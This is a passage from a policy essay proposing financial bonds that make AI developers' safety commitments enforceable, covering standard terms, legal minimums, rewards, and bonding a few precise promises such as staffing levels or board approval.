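An outside body could write standard terms for every developer's bond. Developers could then decline to sign, but they couldn't quietly loosen the wording. The terms should also require a developer to list each important change to its framework and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment, as Zhu proposes. The marked-up copy that Anthropic published of one revision showed all five important changes, but the company's written summaries left out two.

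Outsiders would also learn something if a developer refused standard terms. GlobalCapital's *Only investors, not issuers, can save sustainability-linked bonds* describes a similar test for governments, in which an investor challenges a government to issue bonds tied to its own climate target, and a refusal suggests that the government doesn't expect to meet it. A developer might have a better reason to refuse, since it could reasonably distrust the adjudicator.

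A legal minimum would stop developers from promising too little. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that existing laws and codes have much in common, including risk assessment, risk mitigation and, in nearly all cases, security for model weights. But a law that requires "measures" without saying how good they must be lets the developer set the standard. The minimum could also become the most that anyone promises if developers risk forfeiting a bond whenever they promise more. It would be better to bond only the required minimum, even though developers will miss some of their more ambitious goals.

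Rewards could persuade developers to post bonds voluntarily. Kölbel and Lambillon found signs that investors accept lower returns in exchange for larger step-ups, so a market can pay companies to risk more. In the example at the start of this section, the developer would need a reward of at least $7.5 billion to choose the strong promise, with its $97 billion forfeit, over the weak one. A government might offer large contracts to developers that make strong promises. It should pay only for precise promises and recover the money after a breach, so that developers can't profit from promises that are vague or broken.

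The easiest remedy to start with is to bond only a few precise promises. GovAI suggests that Anthropic could commit to a minimum level of staff or spending for its safety goals, or require the board's approval before it releases models above a certain capability. An adjudicator could check these promises using payroll records and board minutes, and they are so easy to keep that the developer has little reason to weaken them. However, managers may neglect duties that aren't bonded, and a board could still approve a dangerous model.
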